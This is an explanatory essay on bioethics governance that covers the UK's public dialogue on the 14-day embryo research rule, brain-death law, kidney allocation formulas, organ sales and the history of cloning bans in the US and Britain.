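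The dialogue had two parts. The first was a set of "community conversations", held as workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions in all four nations of the UK. Health charities recruited people whom medical research often misses or who had relevant personal experience. The plan was for about 200 people, and 135 had taken part by February 2026. Their views shaped the materials for the second part, a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people. The polling company Ipsos drew these participants from its panel of 25,000 to reflect the population. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), they would spend 25 hours learning, deliberating and drawing conclusions over six sessions, four online and two in person. Each received £540, and the organisers offered help with childcare, travel and equipment.

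Participants also took part in invented scenes from possible futures, a very different form of public input from the letters sent to the Warnock Committee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* presents nine of these scenes as recordings. In one, a father and daughter discuss embryo research and their Christian faith at the kitchen table. In another, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, talk on a park bench about research into repeated miscarriage.

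A separate oversight group checked that the materials were accurate and balanced. A historian of science chaired it, and its members included a consultant on faith and dialogue, clinicians, ethicists and embryo researchers. One member had worked on the 2016 Cambridge experiments, and another was on the HFEA when it recommended 28 days. The group needed people who knew the science, but an opponent of extension could reasonably ask how independent it was. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics itself supports reform, and in a June 2026 briefing it urged the government to "act now" to update the 1990 Act, though it took no position on the number of days.

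The organisers wanted to know what participants valued and what worried them about keeping, changing or abolishing the rule, and did not ask them to vote. That avoids treating a hundred people as if they could decide for the public, but it gives whoever writes the report a lot of influence. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), minutes of a meeting in April, members of the oversight group asked how the report's writers would weigh different themes, and whether anyone had recorded how participants' views changed. They also advised including the views of people who wanted a limit below 14 days, or no limit.

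At that meeting, Ipsos reported that much the same values had emerged from the community conversations and the summit, but did not say what people thought of 28 days. The council first planned to publish in summer 2026, then promised the dialogue report and its own final report together in the autumn. Neither appears to be out as of early December 2026. Until they are, the 2023 dialogue, which involved 70 people, remains the best evidence of what British people think after studying the subject.

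### Embryo models

Some scientists now work with stem-cell-based embryo models, which the 14-day rule doesn't cover. These are clusters of human stem cells that organise themselves to resemble some part or stage of an embryo. Making one doesn't involve fertilising an egg. Some models resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but they generally lack the tissues needed for implantation and the region where the brain develops. Others reproduce more of the embryo and reach the start of organ formation.

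These models might make longer embryo culture unnecessary for some purposes. They can't replace it altogether, because scientists need real embryos to check whether a model is accurate. So both sides of the 28-day debate can cite them.

Embryo models also bring back the question of what an embryo is, which the Warnock settlement had managed to avoid. A model has no fertilisation date for an inspector to count from. A regulator could limit models to the stage a normal embryo reaches on day 14, but someone would then have to judge what stage a model had reached. If a model very closely resembled a 20-day embryo, it would also be hard to explain why scientists could grow the model but not the embryo, unless what matters is where each came from.

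Australia treats some of these models as embryos, which the Nuffield Council says has effectively halted the research there. Britain has no specific law on them, but in 2024 the university research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice. The Nuffield Council supports the code for now but doubts that it will be enough if models develop something like a capacity for pain. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct and to ban a few uses, such as placing a model in a woman or an animal to start a pregnancy. It also wants Parliament to set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator tries out rules on a small scale before making them permanent. In 2025 the ISSCR told scientists to submit all three-dimensional models to review and prohibited growing one to the point where it could survive as a baby.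 *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues.

The council's approach looks better than Australia's while the models are still crude. But a law that permanently declared them distinct from embryos would become harder to justify as the models became less crude.

### Mitochondrial donation

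Britain has already revised the 1990 settlement on a subject about as sensitive as the 14-day rule. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and children inherit them from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To try to prevent this, doctors in Newcastle fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, remove the chromosomes from the donor's egg, and replace them with the parents' chromosomes from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. A girl can pass those mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

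Parliament prepared for mitochondrial donation well before anyone could offer it to patients. When it amended the Act in 2008, it banned the use of altered eggs and embryos in treatment but let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease, through regulations that both Houses had to approve. From 2011 to 2014 an HFEA expert panel reviewed the safety of the techniques three times. The Nuffield Council judged in 2012 that the techniques would be ethical if they proved safe enough. The HFEA then consulted the public, and the health department consulted again on draft regulations. Church of England officials and Catholic bishops asked MPs to wait for more research. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

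Even then, the HFEA commissioned another scientific review before it licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017, and it considers each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team announced the births of eight children, all apparently free of mitochondrial disease. Their births show that a cautious sequence of decisions can end in treatment, though the children are too few and too young to establish that the technique is safe over a lifetime.

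The 2015 vote was on one exception for one group of patients, and Parliament could hold it without reopening the rest of the Act. The 14-day rule has no provision for being changed this way. The HFEA has complained, in a statement quoted by the Progress Educational Trust, that some changes would mean reopening the entire Act, and that Parliament rarely finds the time. It has suggested that it could be given the power to extend the limit for particular projects. The HFEA's *Authority papers* (2024) recognise the risk that people would see the regulator as "writing its own rules", and suggest regular reports to a parliamentary committee. The parliamentary procedure used for mitochondrial donation offers a safer model. Ministers could propose a new maximum, both Houses would vote on it, and the HFEA would decide only which projects needed the extra time. The limit would be easier to change,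 but Parliament would still have to approve any new maximum in public.

### France's scheduled revisions

French law requires regular reviews of its bioethics rules rather than leaving the timing to ministers. When Parliament passed the first bioethics laws in 1994, it required itself to re-examine them after five years. The interval is now seven years. Since 2011 the national ethics committee has also had to organise a public consultation, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, before any reform. The 2018 consultation involved meetings around the country, a website for comments and a citizens' panel.

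A fixed review date has advantages. Scientists don't need to win a place on the government's agenda, and opponents know when they will next get a hearing. Nobody has to pretend that the current law is final. Subjects that nobody is lobbying about, or that embarrass a government, still come up.

In practice, all three revisions have come late, the first by five years in 2004, the second by two years in 2011 and the third by three years in 2021. Parliament has also acted between revisions. In 2013 it replaced a ban on embryo research, which had allowed exceptions, with a system of authorisation. Opponents complained that it had not held the consultation first. Because each revision covers many subjects, the most controversial of them tends to dominate. In 2021 that was access to IVF for single women and lesbian couples, which Parliament approved although opponents had been very active in the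 consultation. The same law put a 14-day limit on embryo culture into French statute for the first time, five years after scientists had cultured embryos for almost that long.

Nearly all of France's changes to its law on embryo research have made it more permissive. Scheduled revision therefore offers little comfort to anyone worried about a slippery slope, even though it gives them a regular chance to argue their case. The ethics committee opened its consultation for the next revision in early 2026. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the new law might mean for embryos, stem cells and embryo models. Parliament has until August 2028 to re-examine the current law. A presidential election falls in spring 2027, so a different government will probably write the bill.

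## How did organ transplantation get its rules on death and on who receives an organ?

A patient on a ventilator whose brain had stopped working was as new to the law as the embryo in the dish. For centuries people had recognised death by the absence of breath and pulse, which worked because the brain, heart and lungs fail together. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, signals the chest muscles to draw in air. If an injury destroys it, breathing stops, and the heart soon stops for lack of oxygen. If the heart stops first, the brain dies within minutes.

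A ventilator can push air into the lungs of a patient whose brain no longer drives breathing, and the heart can keep beating because it doesn't need a signal from the brain. The President's Commission's *Defining Death* (1981) describes such patients as having fixed pupils and making no movement except the rise and fall of the chest caused by the machine. It reported that in adults the heart usually stopped within two to ten days. Until then the patient was warm, had a pulse, and counted as alive under the old test of heartbeat and breathing.

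Transplant surgeons were particularly interested in these patients, because organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops reaching them. But surgeons may not take a vital organ from a living person, a principle now known as the dead donor rule. In May 1968 a team in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall. He had reached the hospital about twenty hours earlier. His family had not consented, and they sued. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead when they operated. According to *Defining Death Anew* (Anne Clinton, 2025), this was the first time an American court accepted the loss of brain function as death.

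### The Harvard committee

The test that doctors adopted came from a committee at Harvard Medical School, which published its report three months after Tucker's operation. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher chaired the committee, and its other members were nine doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. The report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams and colleagues, 1968), gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion of death. Patients with no hope of recovery were a burden to their families and to hospitals, and occupied beds that other people needed. "Obsolete criteria" could also cause controversy when surgeons tried to obtain organs.

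To meet the new criterion, a patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement, no reflexes and no attempt to breathe when doctors switched off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can cause the same signs.

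The committee told doctors to declare the patient dead before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone the law still considered alive. It also recommended that the doctors who made the declaration take no part in a later transplant, to avoid any appearance of self-interest. Yet two of the committee's own members, Joseph Murray and John Merrill, had worked on the first successful kidney transplant, in 1954.

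The report barely explains why a person in this condition is dead. Beecher's committee reasoned that an organ that no longer works and never will again is, for practical purposes, dead. But that is also true of a kidney, and people survive the death of a kidney. The committee needed a further premise to conclude that a person whose brain is dead is also dead, and it didn't argue for one.

### A statute that avoided the philosophy

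Beecher thought doctors could make the change without legislation, because American courts treated the time of death as a medical fact. Kansas passed a statute anyway in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme. It gave two definitions of death and mentioned transplantation, so critics worried that a person might count as dead for organ donation but alive for every other purpose.

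Alexander Capron, a lawyer, and Leon Kass, a physician, proposed a better model in 1972. They distinguished four levels at which to define death: the basic concept, general physiological standards, the criteria for applying those standards, and particular tests. They wanted the law to set only the general standards. Doctors would keep improving the tests, and legislators would not need to agree on the concept.

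By 1980 about half the states had passed statutes on brain death, in several versions. In May of that year Capron, now executive director of the President's Commission, met representatives of the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and the body now called the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states. All three organisations gave up their own model statutes for a joint text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. When the Commission unanimously endorsed it in July 1981, the groups best placed to oppose it in state legislatures had already approved it.

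Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards". The commission advised states to keep the statute separate from their laws on organ donation and on withdrawing treatment.

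The commission had also heard from religious scholars, including two rabbis from the same university who disagreed. J. David Bleich held that under Jewish law a person is not dead until the blood stops flowing, while Moses Tendler compared the loss of all brain function to decapitation. The anti-abortion movement was the main opponent of reform in the embryo debates, but its leaders supported a brain-death statute as long as it required the loss of the whole brain. The philosopher Germain Grisez thought that a clear line between the living and the dead would relieve some of the pressure to legalise euthanasia. The movement leaders' support must have made state legislators' work much easier.

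Roughly three-quarters of the states have the act's model text or something close to it, and all recognise brain death in some form. Sources differ on how many states adopted the act, mostly because they count different things. Clinton gives 37 states. The Organ Donation Alliance counts versions of it in 39 states and the District of Columbia. In *Brain Death Statutes*, the law professor Thaddeus Pope cites the Uniform Law Commission's figure of 40 out of 56 jurisdictions, including territories, and adds that the other 16 have similar rules, some made by judges. Brian and Cook-Deegan write that every state adopted a statute modelled on the commission's report, but this overstates the case because courts made the rule in some states.

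### Is a brain-dead patient dead?

The commission supplied the premise that the Harvard committee had left out. It argued that death happens to the organism as a whole, since cells and single organs can survive for a while in a corpse. A living body regulates itself and coordinates its parts, mainly through the brain. On this "whole brain" view, breath and heartbeat are only signs that this system is working, and a ventilator makes them misleading.

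The commission conceded that singling out the brain was "arbitrary in the sense of representing a choice", since people also die without a liver or skin, but it thought there were good reasons for the choice. Some critics argued that a patient was dying rather than dead if doctors could keep the patient's temperature, blood pressure and metabolism steady. The commission replied that a ventilator does the work of the chest muscles but cannot replace the many functions of the brainstem.

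Some philosophers wanted to go further and treat the permanent loss of consciousness as death. The commission refused, because that definition would have counted Karen Quinlan as dead, a young woman in a vegetative state who had been breathing on her own for five years. It also noted that people disagreed about what makes someone a person. It wrote that "philosophical refinement" beyond a certain point might not be necessary for public policy.

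Some of the commission's staff thought it had stopped refining too early. In Gray's survey, they complained of "incoherence", and one recalled that the commission was "determined to uphold the emerging consensus", whether or not that consensus had a theoretical basis.

Later cases have cast doubt on the whole-brain argument. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the bodies of brain-dead patients had survived for at least a week, some for months or years, and one boy's for about twenty years. In December 2013 doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, brain dead after an operation on her throat. Her family moved her to New Jersey, the one state where, as *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains, people with religious objections can insist on the older heart-and-lung definition. She went through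 puberty there before her heart stopped in June 2018, and she has two death certificates dated more than four years apart.

A brain-dead body that grows and matures for years is hard to describe as a collection of disconnected parts. The President's Council on Bioethics more or less conceded this in 2008, but most of its members kept the brain-death standard and gave it a new justification. They argued that an organism lives by engaging with its surroundings, above all through the drive to breathe, and that a brain-dead patient has permanently lost this ability. In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), James Bernat, a neurologist who has written on the subject since the 1980s, defends a justification closer to the original. He argues that machines keep many parts alive while the organism as a whole has ceased to exist. His opponents agree that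 death is the end of the organism as a whole, but they argue that in these patients the organism still exists.

A second problem is that the statute requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but some patients who meet the standard American tests for brain death retain some function in the hypothalamus. This small region at the base of the brain controls the release of a hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Without the hormone, patients pass large amounts of dilute urine. Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who meet the tests retain enough hypothalamic function to prevent this, probably because the region gets much of its blood from arteries that the swelling inside the skull doesn't close.

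The American Academy of Neurology's ethics committee has answered that the surviving function is inconsequential, and that the act leaves the method of determining death to accepted medical standards. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that this confuses the criterion set by law with the tests doctors choose. The objection is correct as a reading of the statute. Medical standards can tell a doctor how to find out whether all functions have ceased, but they can't change the requirement that all of them cease. The neurologists may still be right about the medicine, since few people would say that a patient is alive because the brain still controls one gland. Britain mostly avoids the difficulty because its doctors test for the permanent loss of brainstem function, a standard that identifies nearly the same patients.

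### The failed revision

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to redraft the act. Scientific American reported that more than 100 experts were invited to take part. One option in the 2023 draft would have aligned the law with what doctors actually test for: permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that this would replace whole-brain death with "partial brain death", and asked the drafters to keep the existing wording.

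The disputes went beyond wording. Ariane Lewis, a neurologist at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, studied comments from 41 organisations and found that most supported revising the act. But patient advocacy groups wanted doctors to get the family's consent before stopping a ventilator after a declaration of death, which medical organisations opposed. In the autumn of 2023 the Uniform Law Commission paused the work indefinitely because it feared few states would adopt the result. Its drafting committee announced, "we will continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent".

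*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a 2025 commentary, argues that the commissioners could no longer agree once they learned that biological life could continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Clinton blames the original drafters, who won wide support by leaving the philosophical questions unanswered, and thinks a successful revision will have to be based on clearer principles.

Clinton is probably right about the source of the trouble, but the remedy looks doubtful. Soon after the commission's report appeared, Bernat, Culver and Gert criticised it in *Defining Death in Theory and Practice* and proposed a clearer statute, under which all death is brain death and a stopped heart is the usual evidence of it. Canada's Law Reform Commission published much the same proposal in 1981, but by Bernat's account Manitoba was the only Canadian jurisdiction to adopt it. The vaguer American text became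 law in most of the United States and worked well for decades. Replacing it with a more principled text would first require agreement on the principles, and people are further apart on those now than they were in 1980.

For now, doctors keep using tests for death that don't quite match the law. Nevada dealt with part of the problem in 2017 by naming the medical guidelines doctors must use.

### Restarting the circulation

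Most donors used to be brain dead, but a growing share are patients who die after their families decide to withdraw life support. Once the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes to make sure it won't restart on its own, then declare death under the act's circulatory standard. Lack of blood flow damages the organs during the wait. In a technique called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons block the arteries to the brain soon after the declaration, then connect the body to a pump that restores the flow of warm blood to the organs.

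The American College of Physicians called for a pause in the technique in 2021. Critics argue that circulation has not stopped irreversibly if surgeons are about to restart it, and that surgeons ensure that the brain dies by blocking the arteries. Defenders reply that the act's drafters never meant "irreversible" so strictly. Capron told Bernat that he and his colleagues had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably and had meant "permanent," which means that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it.

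That helps with ordinary donation after the heart stops, where nobody restarts circulation. It helps less here, because blood flows again through most of the body. Anyone defending the technique has to argue that only circulation to the brain matters. Bernat and his colleagues wanted that view in the statute, but the drafters left it out to keep everyone's support.

The dispute grew in 2025. In July, three New York cardiologists argued in *The New York Times* that the law should count irreversibly comatose patients on life support as dead, partly to increase the supply of organs. The same month, the federal health department published its review of 351 cases in which one regional organ agency started but did not complete the donation process. Investigators found worrying features in 103 cases and concluded that at least 28 patients might not have been dead when the process began. NPR's *An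 organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the U.S. transplant system has now approved its first national policy on restarting circulation in donors. Critics say the policy does little for safety and leaves the ethical question unanswered.

### The Seattle committee

Even when everyone agrees that a donor is dead, there are never enough organs, so somebody has to decide who gets them. Americans first argued publicly about this kind of choice when dialysis machines were scarce. In 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner and his colleagues developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which allowed people with failed kidneys to have dialysis repeatedly for years. The clinic that opened in Seattle in 1962 had room for only a few of the people who would die without dialysis.

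Doctors first ruled out patients they considered medically unsuitable, including children and people over 45. The county medical society appointed a committee of seven to choose among the rest. The members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon, and they all served anonymously and without pay. Nobody gave them any criteria, so they made their own. They considered each candidate's income, education, occupation, marriage, dependants and emotional stability, and discussed whether active church work was a sign of good character.

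The journalist Shana Alexander described their meetings in *Life* magazine in November 1962, and the article did lasting damage to the idea of judging patients by their social worth. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the lawyer Jesse Dukeminier wrote that the committee's choices amounted to "the bourgeoisie sparing the bourgeoisie", and that the region was no place for a Thoreau with bad kidneys. The members seem to have been conscientious, and several found the work painful. But seven people judging the value of a life could hardly avoid measuring it against their own. Rejected patients were given no reasons, and they had no published rule to cite and no way to appeal.

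The theologians Paul Ramsey and James Childress argued in 1970 that once doctors had decided who could benefit, patients should be chosen from that group by lottery or queue, because either method would treat their lives as equally valuable. Congress then removed most of the problem for dialysis. From 1973 the federal Medicare programme paid for the treatment of almost everyone with kidney failure, and clinics bought more machines, but no such solution existed for organs.

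### From a committee to a formula

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 set up a task force to study organ transplantation and called for a national network to match donors with patients. The task force, whose 25 members included Childress, reported in 1986. It described donated organs as a national resource that doctors held in trust for the public, and concluded that the public should help decide how to share them. It said patients should be selected by medical criteria that were publicly stated and fairly applied, and that time on the waiting list should decide between patients who were otherwise equal.

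The network began national operations in 1987. Its committees of surgeons, other specialists, patients and donor families draft each allocation rule and usually have statisticians simulate its effects. The network publishes the draft for comment before its board votes. Federal regulations require it to base its rules on sound medical judgement and not to favour patients because of where they live without a good medical or practical reason. In 2017 a 21-year-old woman in New York who needed new lungs sued because the rules offered local lungs first to less urgent patients across the river in New Jersey. The network changed the rule within days. Patients turned down by the Seattle committee would have had no comparable rules to challenge.

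Kidneys, for example, are allocated by a formula. A computer first removes anyone who is incompatible with the donor, then sorts the rest into priority classes, with former living donors and children ahead of most adults for many kidneys. Within each class, it ranks patients by points. Here are two invented adults in the same class, scored under the rules in force in 2025.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
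| --- | --- | --- |
| Years waiting (1 point each) | 6 years: 6 | 3 years: 3 |
| Share of donors ruled out by the patient's antibodies | 10%: 0 | 92%: 6.71 |
| Match with the donor on one group of tissue markers | Full match: 2 | One mismatch: 1 |
| Distance from the donor hospital | Same hospital: 2 | 125 nautical miles: 1 |
| Total | 10 | 11.71 |

Patient B gets the offer, despite having waited half as long as A. Only about 8% of donors would be compatible with B, so B might never receive a kidney without extra priority, while A can expect other offers. If A had waited eight years instead of six, A would have come first. A patient whose antibodies rule out almost every donor gets 202.1 points for that alone, about as many as for 200 years of waiting.

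None of these numbers is purely medical. Someone had to decide that having donated a kidney should count for as much as four years on the list. The rules also offer the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adults predicted by a separate formula to live longest after a transplant, which favours the young. The rules reflect judgements about fairness as much as the Seattle committee's choices did, but they leave out jobs, marriages and church attendance, and anyone can read them and object. Researchers have also trained AI models to predict people's judgements in such cases.

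A published formula can still be unfair in ways that take years to notice. Laboratories used to estimate kidney function with an equation that raised the result for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so many joined the waiting list later than they should have. The network banned the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of those affected. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had been credited with an average of about two years of extra waiting time. Because every patient's points were on record, the network could identify who had lost waiting time and restore it.

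Compliance is currently the weaker part of the system. *The New York Times* reported in February 2025 that organ agencies had passed over patients at the top of the list in nearly a fifth of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, several times as often as a few years earlier. The agencies often said they were trying to place organs before they spoiled. Sometimes that was surely true, but a fair formula does little to protect patients if the people applying it can skip them.

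### Selling organs

The 1984 act also made it a crime to buy or sell an organ for transplantation. Congress was reacting to a Virginia doctor who had lost his medical licence and who announced plans in 1983 to broker kidneys, including some from poor people abroad. Nearly every country now has a similar ban, and the World Health Organization supports such bans.

Iran is the exception, and since 1988 has let living people sell a kidney through a regulated programme. A patients' association introduces buyers to sellers. The government gives the seller a fixed sum and a year of health insurance, and the buyer or a charity usually adds to the payment. Iranian doctors reported that the programme had eliminated the waiting list for kidneys by 1999. Critics reply that many poor Iranians with kidney failure never got a diagnosis or a place on the list.

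The case for allowing kidney sales begins with the shortage. About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, most healthy people can live with one, and thousands of patients die on the list or become too sick for a transplant. In 1998 the philosopher Janet Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that if selling a kidney is a poor person's best option, a ban takes it away without providing a better one.

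Opponents answer that debt can come close to forcing people to sell, and that a market affects even people who don't sell. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found that in parts of southern India where selling was common, moneylenders had begun to treat a kidney as collateral. Sellers also seem to fare badly. A study published in 2002 followed up 305 people who had sold kidneys in Chennai, nearly all of them to pay off debts. Their average family income had fallen by a third, and three-quarters were still in debt. Those sales were mostly illegal, but when the Iranian urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 people who had sold a kidney legally in Iran, 85 per cent said they would definitely not do it again.

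These results are strong evidence against the markets that have existed. But no country has tried a system that pays well, spreads the money over years, guarantees lifelong care and gives each kidney to whoever is first on the public list, so the results are weaker evidence about that kind of system. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024, and again in 2025, would create something close to it. People who gave a kidney to a stranger would receive a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, and the network would allocate the kidney by its usual rules.

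## Why did bans on cloning babies come easily and agreement on cloned embryos not?

On 23 February 1997 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute had taken a cell from a ewe's udder and fused it with another sheep's egg after removing the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA. The egg began to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it, and a third sheep carried the embryo to term. The lamb, Dolly, was a genetic twin of the ewe that supplied the udder cell, but six years younger. Scientists had cloned mammals before, but only from embryonic or fetal cells.

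The method, called nuclear transfer, had two possible uses in people. A doctor could place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb in the hope of a baby (reproductive cloning), or a scientist could experiment on the embryo and destroy it (research cloning). Almost everybody who spoke on the subject wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning for much the same reasons they disagreed about other embryo research. Both uses start with the same embryo, so it was hard to ban one without taking a side on the other.

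### An answer in about 90 days

The day after the news broke, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which he had set up in 1995, to report within 90 days. A week later he barred federal funding for human cloning. The commission's eighteen members included Alexander Capron and James Childress, who had helped shape the American rules on death and on organ allocation. The commission delivered its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), on 9 June, about two weeks late.

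The chair, Harold Shapiro, admitted in the covering letter that the members could not agree on all the ethical issues. They did agree that any attempt to clone a child would be "unacceptably dangerous to the fetus". Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 fused eggs, and nobody knew what the failures would look like in humans.

The commission also heard that a cloned child might feel less of an individual, that parents might come to treat children as objects, and that cloning might lead to eugenics. But its witnesses disagreed about how much these objections mattered. Some religious thinkers held that cloning a child was wrong in itself, while others thought it could be justified in some circumstances under strict regulation. Another view was that people have a right to reproduce as they choose. The safety argument avoided these disagreements. The commission reasoned that the risk to the child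 might justify a ban even if cloning fell under a fundamental right to procreate. People who thought cloning offended human dignity and people who thought infertile couples were entitled to it could therefore agree not to try it on a child in 1997.

An argument from present danger supports a ban only while the danger lasts, so the commission recommended a federal law against reproductive cloning that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. An oversight body would report on the science and the ethics before then. "Time is an ally," the commission wrote. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, it accepted that psychological and social harms might be enough to justify a ban later, but said people needed more time to discuss them. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, proposed a bill the day the recommendations were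 released, but Congress never passed it. A draft of the bill in the papers of the White House's Domestic Policy Council would have required the commission to advise, four and a half years after enactment, on whether to continue the ban.

The commission left out research on cloned embryos. It explained that a government panel, the administration and Congress had all recently examined embryo research, and that cloning an embryo for research raised no new moral issue. As Baptist Press pointed out, this left private laboratories free to clone embryos for research. Pat Mooney, who ran a campaign group now called the ETC Group, complained that the commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues" and reduced the debate to safety.

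Mooney's description is fair but less damaging than it sounds. In three months, eighteen people could agree only on a narrow answer, and Shapiro said openly in his letter that they had chosen to give one. Leaving out embryos turned out to be the more serious problem.

### One embryo and two ways to write a ban

In November 1998 scientists in Wisconsin announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. If scientists could clone an embryo from a patient and take stem cells from it, those cells might grow into tissue that the patient's immune system would accept. This gave scientists and patient groups a strong reason to want cloned embryos. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning law around the world, notes that divisions over regulation became apparent as people realised that cloning had uses besides reproduction.

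A legislature can try to prevent cloned babies by banning either the creation of cloned embryos or only their transfer to a womb. Banning their creation is the safer method because it leaves no cloned embryos to implant, but it also bans research that uses them. Opponents of embryo research thought a ban on transfer alone would be unenforceable once laboratories had a stock of cloned embryos. They also objected that it would let scientists create embryos that nobody could legally allow to be born, so the government would in effect be requiring their destruction.

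So each side could support a ban on cloned babies but found the other side's version unacceptable. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### The President's Council prints both sides

President George W. Bush, who wanted a total ban, created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001. Its chair was Leon Kass, a physician who had worked with Capron on defining death and had publicly called for a ban on human cloning in 1997. Bush's order said the council need not be guided by "an overriding concern to find consensus". In the preface to the council's *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), Kass wrote that the members had not suppressed their disagreements to reach "a single, watered-down position".

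The 17 members who took part lined up as follows when they considered each use of cloning by itself.

| | Permit now, with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To produce children | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| For research | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Congress needed a policy on reproductive and research cloning at once, so the President's Council on Bioethics offered two proposals, each argued at length by its own supporters. Both included a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. Ten members wanted to add a four-year moratorium on research cloning, which would lapse if Congress did nothing further. The other seven wanted research to go ahead promptly under licence. The council repeated some passages word for word in both proposals so that a reader could read either one on its own.

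The majority argued that nobody had yet shown, even in animals, that stem cells from cloned embryos could do anything other stem cells couldn't. They said a pause would give scientists time to produce the evidence and opponents time to persuade the public. It would also give researchers a reason to help design regulations, since they had little incentive to do so while they could work without any. The minority replied that only doing the research would show what it could achieve, because animal experiments could never provide the understanding of human disease that patients needed. They also thought it odd to halt work on cloned embryos when private laboratories could create ordinary embryos for research with almost no oversight. Their proposed rules would have required a licence, tracked every cloned embryo and limited its development to 14 days, much as in Britain.

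The ten members in the majority supported the moratorium for different reasons. Some thought it always wrong to create an embryo in order to destroy it, and saw the moratorium as a partial step. Others approved of the research in principle but wanted better evidence or proper regulation first, or did not want to override the objections of so many fellow citizens. The council had declined to seek consensus, but it still formed a majority and acknowledged its members' differing reasons in print.

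Kass's method produced a report that is better to read than the 1997 one. The arguments are stronger because their own supporters wrote them, and a reader who rejects the majority's conclusion can find a serious defence of the alternative. But the report gave Congress less to act on. Carl Feldbaum, president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, told PBS (2002) that the moratorium had the backing of only "a slim majority". The earlier commission had sought consensus and found some, but its report didn't lead to a federal law either. The difference in method probably didn't matter much to legislators who were already deadlocked over the embryo.

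Critics had said from the start that Bush and Kass had stacked the council with opponents of cloning. Its executive director, who had an interest in defending it, replied in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone* that it was "not stacked with anti-cloners, pro-lifers, or even Republicans". The votes partly support this reply. A panel chosen to deliver the White House's policy would probably have produced a majority for a permanent ban on research cloning, but only seven of the 17 members wanted one. Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported that some conservatives were disappointed, and quoted the bioethicist Nigel Cameron as saying the report showed the panel was not a tool of the political right.

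The charge became harder to dismiss in February 2004, when the White House dropped two of the seven members who had supported research, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. It appointed three new members whose public views were closer to Kass's. Kass denied any political motive. But the council claimed authority because it aired real disagreement, and that disagreement depended on members whom the president could replace at will.

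### Britain had already answered the harder question

Britain banned the cloning of babies while allowing research on cloned embryos, a combination that Congress could not pass. In 1990 Parliament had allowed scientists to create embryos for research under licence, so permitting research cloning only required extending the existing system. In the winter of 2000–01 both Houses approved regulations that added the study of serious disease to the permitted purposes, by 366 votes to 174 in the Commons and 212 to 92 in the Lords.

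Opponents then found a gap in the law. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. In November 2001 the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, persuaded the High Court that the Act therefore didn't cover cloned embryos. Under that ruling, anyone could legally have tried to clone a baby in Britain. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place an embryo in a woman if it had been created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts later held that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos after all, and in 2004 the HFEA licensed a team in Newcastle to make them.

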